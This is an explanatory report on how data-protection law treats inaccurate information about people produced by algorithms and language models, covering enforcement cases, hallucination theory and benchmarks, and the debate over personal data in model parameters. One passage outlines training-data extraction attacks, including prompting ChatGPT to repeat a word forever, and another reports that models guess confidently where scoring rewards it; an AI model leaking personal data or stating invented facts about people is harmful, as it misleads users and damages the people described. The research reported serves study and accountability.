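Foodinho, an Italian food-delivery company owned by the Spanish group Glovo, rated its riders by algorithm. The ratings drew on customers' feedback and the riders' work records, and riders with better scores had first choice of delivery slots. In June 2021 the Garante fined the company €2.6 million. It found that Foodinho had not properly explained the system to riders, had no suitable safeguards for the accuracy and fairness of the ratings, and gave riders no adequate way to obtain human review or contest decisions, including those that cut them off from work. The legal grounds included the GDPR's principle of fairness and transparency, its rules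 on informing people, and the safeguards that Article 22 requires for automated decisions.

The main faults in the Foodinho case were that the company had not adequately checked its system's outputs and had used them to allocate work. The Garante did not need to prove that any particular rider had the wrong score. It was also concerned about the inputs, and ordered the company to verify that the data behind the ratings were accurate and relevant and to prevent discriminatory use of customer feedback. A customer's thumbs-down can accurately record that customer's opinion but still be poor evidence about the rider, if the restaurant was late with the food or the customer was prejudiced.

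In the Dutch case, the problem was the input data. For years the Dutch tax authority kept a list, called FSV, of more than 270,000 people it connected with possible fraud. Being listed could have serious effects, such as being refused a payment plan for a tax debt. In April 2022 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €3.7 million for six breaches of data-protection law. The largest part, €1 million, was for having no legal basis for the list. Another €750,000 was for breaching the accuracy principle, because the list held incorrect and outdated information and named some people as possible fraudsters without justification. The regulator also found that staff had been told to judge the risk of fraud partly by people's nationality and appearance.

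FSV was largely a store of records, the kind of file the drafters of the accuracy principle had in mind, so the regulator could apply the principle directly. But correcting every entry would not have made the list lawful, because the tax authority had no legal basis for keeping it. The regulator had already fined the same authority €2.75 million in December 2021 over its handling of childcare benefits, where a system for selecting risky applications had used whether the applicant was Dutch as one of its indicators. Using an applicant's nationality this way could still be discriminatory even if it was recorded correctly.

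The American case comes closest to the fraud example. The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, relied on its power to act against unfair business practices. In December 2023 it announced a settlement with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used facial recognition in hundreds of shops to look for people it suspected of theft or other misconduct. The system alerted staff when it matched a shopper to a stored image. According to the FTC's complaint, it produced thousands of false positives, and employees followed innocent customers, searched them, told them to leave or called the police.

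The FTC alleged that Rite Aid stored blurred and poorly lit images, which are hard to match accurately. It said the company neither tested the system's accuracy before using it nor asked its vendors for evidence of such tests, and did not monitor the rate of false matches afterwards or adequately train staff to expect them. According to the FTC, one stored image set off more than 900 alerts within days at over 130 shops across the country, which monitoring should have revealed. The FTC also said that false matches were more likely in shops in areas with mainly Black or Asian populations. The settlement included no fine, but it banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images and any algorithms built from them. Rite Aid disputed the allegations about facial recognition, and no court ruled on them because the case was settled.

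A much larger penalty in 2026 did not depend on accuracy. The Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers and covered incidents between 2018 and 2022. The regulator based the fine on Article 22 and the duty to inform people under Article 13. The fault was in how Uber used the outputs, so proof that every suspicion was correct would not by itself have answered the objection that no human had taken the decision. Uber has appealed and told Reuters that its policies include human reviews, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

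### Accuracy in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the accuracy of the product itself. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. High-risk systems include many used to recruit or evaluate workers, assess creditworthiness, or help public authorities grant, reduce or withdraw benefits. The developer must state the system's level of accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions. Like the GDPR and the ICO's guidance, Article 15 sets no minimum figure.

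Article 15 applies mainly to the company that develops the system, while the GDPR's accuracy principle binds the controller, which is often the customer. The two should complement each other, because a benefits authority can hardly assess a system without the developer's test results. But the developer could state the level of accuracy simply as "95% accurate", and the authority would learn little from that without the precision, the recall and the proportion of fraudsters in the test. The act's separate rules on instructions help somewhat, because they also require, where appropriate, information on how well the system performs for particular groups of people.

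The article also requires developers of systems that continue to learn while in use to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. This could easily happen in the benefits example if the authority investigated only flagged claimants and then trained the system on the frauds it found. The system would learn more and more about the kinds of people it already flags. However, Article 15 gives Mr Ford no right to have a false statement about him corrected, so he has to rely on data-protection law for that.

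These requirements were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems used in areas such as employment, credit and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Developers should check the current consolidated text of the act to see which dates apply.

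### The UK's new rules on automated decisions

The UK has made automated decisions easier. On 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, without retroactive effect (Erskine-Fox, 2026, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). Organisations may now make significant decisions about people without meaningful human involvement if they provide safeguards. Stricter limits remain for special category data, such as information about health or ethnicity (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). The ICO describes the change as a move to "a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted by the law blog Inside Privacy).

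The safeguards require the organisation to tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. They apply to someone like Mr Ford only after the system has made its mistake, which makes precision more important. If the authority automatically suspended payments to everyone it flagged, 4,950 honest people would have to notice the decision, understand it and challenge it. Those who were ill or read English poorly might never do so, and the authority could mistake their silence for evidence that the system was right.

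On 31 March 2026 the ICO published draft guidance on the new articles. Its front page, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), says that the guidance will inform a statutory code. The chapter most relevant to accuracy, *What else do we need to consider?* (2026), repeats the requirements of Recital 71 and suggests ways to meet them, such as manually reviewing a sample of automated decisions for bias, adjusting thresholds, retraining the model or adding human checks. It also states that monitoring a system's statistical accuracy does not count as human intervention, because it involves no significant decision about a specific person. Someone would still have to review Mr Ford's case even if an analyst found that only 15% of flags were correct and used that finding to improve next year's system.

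An ICO report on recruitment, published on the same day, went further on openness. It drew on evidence from more than 30 employers. Many said their tools only supported human decisions, but the ICO found that in practice there was often no meaningful human involvement. Inside Privacy reports that the ICO said job applicants should understand when an employer uses automation and how accurate the tool is. Elsewhere the ICO says that a data protection impact assessment, the written risk analysis required before high-risk processing, should explain any relevant variation or margins of error in a system's performance. To follow this advice, an employer would have to find out its tool's error rates, which Rite Aid allegedly never did.

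The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on the draft on 29 May. Arnold & Porter reported in August that the final version was due that summer. The Information Commission took over from the ICO on 30 September with the same role and powers, according to the government's announcement, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). On 13 November, the regulator's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming".

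Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the regulator to write the statutory code, which will cover the use of personal data in AI and automated decisions. Arnold & Porter expect it to take effect in 2027 and to carry more weight than ordinary guidance, because courts would have to take it into account in relevant cases and the regulator would have to do so in enforcement. On 8 October the regulator also asked for evidence on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on someone's behalf), partly to inform the code. The request has six themes, including fairness and automated decisions, but accuracy is not a separate theme (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*).

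## Why can a model trained on accurate data make false statements about people?

A language model can produce a sentence about anyone a user names, unlike a benefits authority's fraud detector, which gives one kind of output about people already in the authority's files. The model's sentence may be false even if every document in its training text was true. Suppose Helen Gray sits on a town council, and her birthday, 14 May, appears online only in one local newspaper article. A user asks a chatbot for her birthday and it answers "3 September", a date that no document connects with her.

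### From training text to an answer

Developers first collect a very large body of text and split it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. They then train a neural network, a program whose output depends on a huge number of adjustable values called parameters. For each passage, the network calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Engineers call this stage pretraining and its product a base model. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that nothing in the text marks statements as true or false. The base model learns only how such text usually continues.

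When the network processes the article about Ms Gray, the adjustment to its parameters makes "14 May" a little more probable after words like "Helen Gray's birthday is". But the same parameters are also used to produce recipes, computer code and other people's birthdays, and later adjustments may strengthen the effect or gradually erase it. After pretraining, developers train the model further to answer questions, follow instructions and avoid certain errors. Most chatbots use a model that has gone through this stage, called post-training.

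When a user asks for Ms Gray's birthday, the chatbot's software gives the model the question as a text to continue. The model calculates probabilities for the next token, and the software picks one, often partly at random, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P("14 May") = P("14") × P("May", given "14")

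If the model gives "14" a probability of 5%, and "May" after "14" a probability of 20%, the chatbot will produce the right date, 14 May, about once in 100 attempts. Most of its other answers will be wrong dates that read just as fluently.

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) give the example of a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch at a named restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful because many people write that. A program that uses the same probabilities to compose whole sentences about what named people had for lunch will mostly write false ones.

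Unlike a payroll file, a language model has no entry for each person that someone could read. The only way to find out what it will say about someone is to ask it, and the answer may change from one attempt to the next. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats such incompatible answers as a sign that the model has no stable answer. Models seldom make mistakes about facts that appear in thousands of documents, such as Einstein's birthday, although they have no entry for Einstein either.

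### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model will make errors even if every statement in its training data is true. They extend an earlier theorem by Kalai and Vempala to cover questions from users and answers such as "I don't know".

The proof concerns arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. A model can learn to spell "birthday" from thousands of examples because the spelling is always the same, but it can't work out Ms Gray's birthday from other people's. In OpenAI's comparison, a program can learn from labelled photographs to tell cats from dogs, but no program could learn to work out a pet's birthday from its photograph.

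Suppose a model's training text contains 10,000 statements of people's birthdays, all correct. Many repeat the birthdays of celebrities, but 2,000 are about people whose birthday appears only once. Kalai and colleagues call the share of statements that appear only once the singleton rate, which is 20% in this example.

The model may have memorised the dates of all 2,000 of those people. Their number matters because it indicates how many other people are missing from the text. If one statement in five so far has concerned a person who appears only once, about one in five of the next statements will probably concern somebody new. This way of estimating what a sample has missed goes back to Alan Turing.

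If users now ask 10,000 questions about the same mix of people, about 2,000 will concern people whose birthday the model has never processed. It has nothing to infer the date from, so it can only pick one of 365 days, and it will be right about five times in 2,000. The result is roughly 1,995 wrong answers, and more if the model also fails to reproduce some of the dates that were in its training text. (Wrong birth dates are not only a textbook case: one led to a complaint against OpenAI.)

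For large collections, the theorem turns this reasoning into a guarantee. With N training statements and 364 wrong dates for each person, it states that with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It compares the probability of the model's more confident answers in its own output with their probability in the training text, and is zero if the two match. The term before it allows for chance and shrinks as N grows. At N = 10,000 it is about 0.9, which is larger than the singleton rate, so the formula sets no minimum error rate and the example above only illustrates the reasoning on a small scale. With 100 million statements, 20 million of them about people who appear once, the term falls to about 0.015. The error rate is then at least 18% minus δ.

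### How the proof works

Kalai and colleagues get this result by comparing two tasks, writing a true statement and judging whether a given statement is true. They show that a base model that writes well could also serve as a judge. One counts a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and as an error otherwise. One then tests this judge on a set in which half the statements are true and half are false ones picked at random. Leaving prompts aside:

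error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − δ

Suppose a model has never processed a person's birthday and has no other evidence of it. Of the 365 possible dates, one is true and 364 are false, and the model gives each a probability of 1/365. This is below the proof's threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date. It is therefore wrong about all the true statements, which make up half the test, and its error rate is ½. The formula then gives a bound of 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.7%. A program that picks a date at random is wrong 364 times in 365, also 99.7%, so the bound here is almost exactly the true error rate.

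Cleaner training data would not eliminate false statements about people. If nobody could tell from the training text whether "Helen Gray's birthday is 3 September" is true, a model trained on that text cannot reliably avoid writing it when it is false.

### What the theorem assumes

Kalai and colleagues' bound assumes error-free training text and a single way to write each date. Real text meets neither assumption, and they expect both differences to raise the error rate above the bound. They also assume that dates are random and unrelated from one person to the next. This is nearly true of birthdays but less true of someone's job or political views, which a model can partly infer from other information. Such inferences may raise the share of correct answers but can still be wrong about an individual.

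The theorem also assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. Kalai and colleagues call this unrealistic and expect even higher error rates when the assumption doesn't hold. That seems right for a chatbot that people use to look up their neighbours, but if users mostly asked about celebrities, the error rate could be well below the singleton rate.

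The most important factor is calibration, which is how closely a model's probabilities match how often its predictions are correct. During pretraining, a miscalibrated model could improve its predictions by scaling some of its probabilities up or down, so training tends to remove the mismatch. Consistent with this, the base model of OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but much less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred answers.

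According to *Innovation* (2026), one version of the 2023 theorem's bound becomes uninformative once the training collection is large enough. Kalai and Vempala avoid this with a further assumption about how evenly probability is spread over statements absent from the training data. The number of facts that appear only once in that data therefore helps explain why base models err, but it does not give an exact error rate for a commercial chatbot.

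### Declining to answer

None of this makes false statements inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that would never state a falsehood because it combines a calculator with a list of checked answers and otherwise replies "I don't know". A language model that declined every question would also never state a falsehood, and the theorem allows for that. Training text about birthdays consists mostly of dates, so a model that always declined would be badly miscalibrated. δ would then be close to 1 and the bound would have no effect.

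A base model rarely declines to answer, because a sentence that begins "Helen Gray's birthday is" almost always continues with a date. Developers therefore have to use post-training to teach a model to decline, which has partly worked but makes the model somewhat less calibrated. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing over declining. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even guessing a birthday, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, scores better on average than declining. Of ten influential tests they examined, nine gave no credit for declining and the tenth gave only partial credit.

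OpenAI published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of more than 4,000 short factual questions. The last column below shows what each model would score if one point were deducted for each wrong answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

o4-mini scores slightly better on the usual measure, but it gave almost three times as many false answers as the other model. The other model is therefore the better choice for a service that answers questions about people.

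*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version published in Nature, reports a test of a simple way to reduce false answers. A model answered each SimpleQA question twice, checked whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they did not. An invented date tends to change between attempts, so this check catches many invented answers. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the published scores imply that wrong answers fell from 28% to 9%, while right answers fell from 71% to 61%. A leaderboard that counted only right answers would therefore have scored the model ten points lower with the check, even though it gave fewer wrong answers.

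The paper proposes stating the scoring rule in each question. If a wrong answer costs three points and declining costs nothing, answering pays only when the chance of being right is above 75%. When the researchers told four leading models the rule, the double check improved the scores of all four, even where wrong answers carried no penalty. (With no penalty, they changed the check so that the model chose the better of its two answers and did not decline.)

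This part of the argument is less certain than the theorem. The experiment shows that ordinary scoring makes a useful safeguard look bad, but not how often developers have rejected safeguards for that reason. Developers also have other reasons to prefer a chatbot that answers, since users may be annoyed by one that keeps declining.

### Other ways a false statement arises

The single-occurrence argument covers only one kind of error. The table lists others, with invented examples about Ms Gray.

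| Cause | Example of a false statement | Would better training data prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fact appears rarely or never | The wrong birthday | Only if the text gives the right date often enough |
| False source | She was fined for speeding, as a mistaken article reported | Yes, if developers find and remove the error |
| Outdated fact | She is a councillor, after she has lost her seat | Until the next change |
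| Shared name | She went to prison, as another Helen Gray did | Partly, if the text makes clear who is who |
| Fact poorly retained | The wrong university, though several pages name the right one | Not reliably |
| Misread document | Police charged her with theft, when the article states that she reported one | Little |
| Leading prompt | Reasons for a bankruptcy that never happened | Little |

Better training data helps most when a model's errors come from false sources. Language models reproduce errors and popular misconceptions from their training text. Kalai and Vempala accept that false and outdated text causes hallucination, but show that it is not the only cause. To correct the data, however, a developer would have to identify which article about Ms Gray was wrong, out of more text than anyone could read.

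Outdated statements are harder to prevent. A 2023 article that calls Ms Gray a councillor remains an accurate record of that year, but the chatbot may use it to describe her as a councillor after she has left office.

When people share a name, a model can produce a serious falsehood from entirely correct text. If one Helen Gray is a councillor and another has a criminal conviction, a chatbot may describe them as one person. The error may come from the question, since "Who is Helen Gray?" does not identify either woman. Kalai and colleagues leave this kind of ambiguity out of their theory, giving the example of a question about phones that could mean mobiles or landlines. When a name is common, asking the user which person they mean would often be safer than giving any answer.

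Repetition in the training data does not guarantee a correct answer either. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. All three gave a wrong title and a wrong year, and two named the wrong university. Researchers list their publications on websites and CVs, so such facts should appear more than once in the training data, and the theorem gives no reason to expect errors about them. The errors more likely come from the model itself, because its parameters have to hold many kinds of information at once. Kalai and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that a neural network is less reliable than a database built from the same publications.

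That is one reason why many chatbots now retrieve documents, from the web or an organisation's own files, before they answer. Retrieval reduces false statements, but a model can also misreport a page it has just processed. According to Voronoi, the European Broadcasting Union found that AI assistants misrepresented news content in 45% of the cases it evaluated. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why such errors must occur, because one can check the answer against the document. These errors are therefore among the easiest for a deployer to catch. If the search finds nothing useful about Ms Gray, however, the model has only its training to rely on and may guess.

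A leading prompt can introduce the falsehood itself. If a user asks "Why did Helen Gray go bankrupt?" when she did not, the only true answer is that she did not, or that there is no evidence she did. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a text that begins by introducing the names of fifteen elves who do not exist. The only true continuation is a retraction, and such retractions are rare in the text a base model learns from. Developers can train models to question false premises, but this depends more on post-training than on the accuracy of the original data.

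Accurate training data therefore reduces false statements about people without ending them, which is also the ICO's view.

### What current tests measure

*Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* found no widely accepted measure that captures every kind of false statement. Three tests are useful here, but their percentages cannot be compared because each has a different denominator.

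| Test | Subject | What the rate counts | Divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | Public facts about people | Wrong answers | All questions, judging by published results |
| FActScore | Biographies | False claims | All claims in the biographies |
| AA-Omniscience | Six fields, including law and health | Wrong answers | All questions not answered correctly |

OpenAI's *Evaluations hub* lists PersonQA, the company's own test, beside SimpleQA as a test meant to provoke hallucinations. OpenAI's o1 model answered 47% of the questions correctly and hallucinated on 16%, according to Anand (2025), so it presumably declined most of the rest. More capable models are not always safer sources about people. In OpenAI's tests, the newer o3 and o4-mini hallucinated at rates of 33% and 48%, respectively, as reported in Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors*.

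In 2025, eWeek reported that the models on OpenAI's hub had hallucination rates from 13% to 52% on the PersonQA test. These figures are old as of late 2026, and OpenAI has not reported the test consistently since. The hallucination table in its later *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* gives results for SimpleQA but not for PersonQA.

FActScore is closer to how people use chatbots, because the model writes a whole biography and the claims in it are checked. In the GPT-5 system card, which describes the model's safety tests, OpenAI reported that 3.7% of the claims by gpt-5-thinking were false without web browsing. The highest rate among the other models compared was 37.7%. With browsing, OpenAI reported a rate of 1.0% for gpt-5-thinking. Even a low rate can matter in a long answer, because at 3.7% a biography with 30 claims would contain about one false claim on average.

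The most recent results come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall run by the independent firm Artificial Analysis. The test isn't specifically about people. Its original version had 6,000 questions across six subject fields. In October, the firm released *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) without the questions that had become too easy, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

The firm's "hallucination rate" is the percentage of the questions a model failed to answer correctly, not of all questions, on which it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reported that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88% on the original version. Its wrong answers were therefore 88% of the remaining 46% of questions, or about 40% of the whole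 test. Under the firm's method, o1's 16% on PersonQA would become 30%.

On the new version, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. In late October, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* gave a rate of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* gave 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Leading models differ widely in how often they guess, which supports the view that developers can do a great deal to reduce guessing.

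A model can have a low hallucination rate without having the highest accuracy. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the new version, at 68%. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which was 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 48 for Claude Opus 5.5. Combined with the hallucination rates, these scores imply that Carbon answered about 59% of questions correctly and 5% wrongly, and Opus about 65% correctly and 17% wrongly. Although Opus answered more questions correctly, Carbon's tendency to decline to answer would probably be better for somebody like Ms Gray, about whom there is little to know.

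That is still a guess based on questions about law, health and software. Even PersonQA uses only public facts. To measure how often chatbots are wrong about people with little public presence, a tester would need verified facts about thousands of such people and would have to justify collecting them.

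## Does the accuracy principle apply to a language model and its answers?

The accuracy principle covers only personal data, so applying it to a chatbot's false birthday for Ms Gray first requires locating the personal data. They could be in the training text, the model's parameters or the chatbot's answer. European regulators broadly agree about the text and the answer but disagree about the parameters. It is also often unclear which organisation is the controller.

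The training text is the easiest of these. The newspaper article with Ms Gray's birthday contains information about an identifiable living person, so a developer that copies it into a training collection is processing her personal data and is the controller of that copy. If the copy gives a wrong date, the developer holds inaccurate data about her even if no chatbot ever repeats it. The data protection authority (DPA) of the German state of Hamburg takes a lenient view of language models, but its *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) still requires developers to follow data-protection law when they train on personal data. The article about Ms Gray is correct, though, so her complaint has to be about something else.

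### Why a false answer is still personal data

The most detailed guide to the definition is *Opinion 4/2007 on the concept of personal data* (2007), which covers each part of it. The Article 29 Working Party, an advisory body of European regulators before the GDPR, was interpreting the 1995 directive, but the GDPR kept the core of the definition.

The Working Party concluded that "any information" in the definition of personal data need not be "true or proven", because the law lets people challenge incorrect information. Free text in an electronic document can also be personal data, so a chatbot's answer can qualify even though it is prose rather than a database entry.

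Information "relates" to someone if its content, its purpose or its result links it to them, and any one of these links is enough. The Court of Justice later used much the same test in *Nowak*. "Helen Gray's birthday is 3 September" relates to Ms Gray through its content alone, because it is about her.

A person is "identified" when others can distinguish them from everyone else in a group. In the opinion's example, a very common surname will not pick out one person in a whole country but may well do so in a classroom. "Helen Gray" alone might identify nobody, while "Councillor Helen Gray" with the name of her town probably would. The user's question can supply the missing detail. If a user asks when Councillor Gray was born and the chatbot wrongly replies "3 September", the reply is a false statement about her even though it doesn't contain her name.

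The Working Party warned against stretching the rules to situations they were not designed for, but it preferred to keep the definition of personal data wide and to use the flexibility in the rules when applying them would be absurd. The same approach could answer the objection that legislators in the 1990s never had text invented by a language model in mind.

### An invented person with a real name

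Suppose a user asks for a short story about a corrupt mayor, and the model names him Daniel Marsh. Several real people have that name. Under the 2007 tests, the story is not their personal data, because it is not about any of them, nobody will use it to judge them, and the name does not single one of them out.

The result may change if the story names the mayor's town and a real Daniel Marsh is mayor there. The opinion describes a scientific journal that published a woman's X-ray with only her first name. The name was very unusual, and people who knew of her illness could recognise her, so the X-ray was personal data. Local readers could recognise the real mayor in the same way, whatever the developer intended. Clearly labelling the story as fiction would count against treating it as information about him, because the opinion requires considering all the circumstances when deciding whom information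 is about.

Suppose an employer asks a chatbot whether Daniel Marsh, a job applicant, has a criminal record, and it describes a fraud conviction that no Daniel Marsh has ever had. The employer asked about a particular applicant and may reject him because of the reply, so both the purpose and the likely result link the statement to him. The same sentence can therefore be fiction in a conversation about a story and inaccurate personal data in this one, and a filter that checks only the sentence cannot distinguish the two. This applies the purpose and result tests beyond what the Working Party considered in 2007, so a court might decide differently.

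### Hamburg's argument that a model stores no personal data

The Hamburg DPA published its paper in July 2024 to stimulate debate, not as a binding decision. It concluded that a language model contains no personal data, so storing one is not processing under the GDPR. According to a footnote, the accuracy principle therefore does not apply to the model itself. The argument has five premises:

1. A chatbot is more than its model. It also has an interface, filters and often a search tool, so personal data in an answer need not have come from the model.
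2. The model does not contain names. Software splits "Mia Müller" into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller" and turns each into a number.
3. Training stores only relationships between tokens. In some contexts "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does, which would make *Mühe*, the German for "effort". This is a pattern in the language and not a fact about anyone named Mia Müller. The model uses such patterns to compose a new answer and does not look up an old one.
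4. The Court of Justice has treated coded information as personal data when the code points to a person or to something of theirs, as an IP address or a vehicle identification number does. Tokens and the relationships between them have no such function, so they do not "relate" to anybody.
5. Researchers have extracted training text from models, but the law disregards means of identification that are illegal or take disproportionate effort. These attacks require expertise, time and money, and breaking through a developer's safeguards may be an offence under German law.

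The Hamburg DPA also cites the Danish regulator, which compared a model to a statistical report that contains only conclusions drawn from people's data.

The distinction between a chatbot and its model is sound. The point about tokens is true but proves little, because a computer stores every document as numbers, and the 2007 opinion expressly includes information held in binary code. A payroll file contains personal data even though no single character in it is about an employee.

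The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that training keeps only patterns of language. That claim is convincing for word fragments such as "Mü" and "ller". It is less convincing when a model reliably gives a living prime minister's date of birth without searching the web, because German grammar does not determine that date. The paper argues that a model differs from an encrypted file because a key can restore the whole encrypted text, while nothing can restore a model's whole training collection. But a single fact about one person can be personal data, and a model might lose nearly all its training text and still reproduce someone's phone number.

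### What researchers have extracted

Researchers have shown that language models can reproduce personal details from their training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of word-for-word passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including names, phone numbers and email addresses. Two years later Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT, partly by telling it to repeat one word forever.

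Nasr and colleagues put the cost of their attack at about $200. The Hamburg DPA objects that this covers only the queries, and not the researchers' expertise, their time or the work of comparing the results with nine terabytes of text. Researchers need that comparison to prove that a passage came from the training data, but someone who wants a stranger's phone number can check a number by calling it. Users also obtain correct facts about well-known people without any attack, by asking ordinary questions.

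The paper's better point is that plausible personal details in an answer do not prove that the model memorised anything. No training document links "3 September" to Ms Gray, for example. So although extraction research is strong evidence that some models retain some personal data, it does not show that every false statement about a person was already in the parameters.

### Opinion 28/2024

In September 2024 the Irish regulator put the question to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which is responsible for ensuring that the GDPR is applied consistently, because national regulators had no common position. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), issued that December, rejects any general rule that models trained on personal data are anonymous, meaning free of personal data, and tells regulators to examine each model.

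The EDPB considers that models designed to provide personal data from their training can never be anonymous. Its examples are a model that imitates a particular person's voice and one designed to reply with such data when a user asks about a specific person. It is debatable whether a general chatbot belongs in this group, since users ask it who people are even though its developer did not build it as a directory.

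Other models are anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting personal data directly from the model and the likelihood of someone obtaining it through queries, intentionally or not, are both insignificant. This must hold for every person whose data the developer used in training. Regulators must consider all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, so a model open to the public may fail where one that only a company's staff can access would pass. The controller must supply the evidence, and showing that a model resists one known attack does not show that it resists others.

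The EDPB thus bases its analysis on what people can extract from a model rather than, as Hamburg does, on the form of the stored numbers. In its opinion, the EDPB says that personal data may be "absorbed" in the parameters, and that anyone who extracts such data may find it "accurate or inaccurate", with inaccuracies arising because the model infers it statistically. The opinion goes no further on accuracy and does not decide how the principle would apply to parameters, because Ireland had asked about the definition of personal data and the legal grounds for using it.

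Regulators are supposed to take the utmost account of the EDPB's opinion, which gives it more weight than a discussion paper from one German state, Hamburg. Other German regulators are also closer to the EDPB's position than to Hamburg's. Baden-Württemberg's regulator wrote in October 2024 that people may be identifiable from data coded as numbers, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*. The federal commissioner, the BfDI (2025), said when opening a consultation that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. None of these documents binds the Court of Justice, which had not ruled on the point when Hamburg published its paper.

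### Where the duty attaches

The table compares the two views for Ms Gray's birthday.

| Situation | If parameters hold no personal data | If parameters hold personal data about her |
|---|---|---|
| The training text gives a wrong date | The developer has a duty to correct the text | The same |
| A copy of the model sits unused on a server | No duty | The controller of the copy may have a duty |
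| A chatbot gives a user a wrong date | The controller of the answer has a duty | The same, and perhaps a further duty for the model |

On Hamburg's view, the accuracy principle applies only when the chatbot produces an answer. A company could keep a model that would give a false birthday nine times in ten, and it would not breach the principle until the chatbot gave someone a wrong date. But if ten users receive ten different wrong dates, the controller has produced ten inaccurate statements about Ms Gray. It must also take every reasonable step to correct inaccurate data, and the most reasonable step might be to retrain or replace the model, even if the model itself contains no personal data.

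The opposing view also has a problem, because it is unclear what would make a parameter inaccurate. In the earlier example, the model gave "14 May" a probability of 1% and spread most of the rest over other dates. Those probabilities are not a claim that Ms Gray was born on any particular day, just as a 12% risk of default is not a claim that Ms Evans will default. There is a statement to compare with Ms Gray's birth certificate only once the software picks a date. So even if the parameters contain her data, a regulator could most easily establish inaccuracy in the answer.

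Whether the parameters contain personal data still matters for the remedy. If they do not, a filter that reliably blocks the false date could be enough. If they contain inaccurate personal data, the filter leaves those data in place, and Ms Gray could argue that the developer must also change the model. Whether the developer can do so is a separate problem.

### Personal for one holder and not for another

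The Court of Justice's September 2025 judgment in *EDPS v SRB* complicates both views. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular for comments. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, so that Deloitte could not readily tell who had written them. People complained that the SRB had not told them about this. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's institutions, found in their favour, but a lower EU court annulled its decision.

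The Court of Justice of the EU set aside the lower court's ruling and sent the case back (*The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept*, 2025). It held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to its author, without any need to examine the opinion's content, purpose or effects. It also held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone, because a recipient may have no realistic way to identify the people concerned. The Single Resolution Board still had to inform people about the transfer, because that duty arose when it collected their comments and knew who they were. Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach*, reads the judgment as confirming that the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another.

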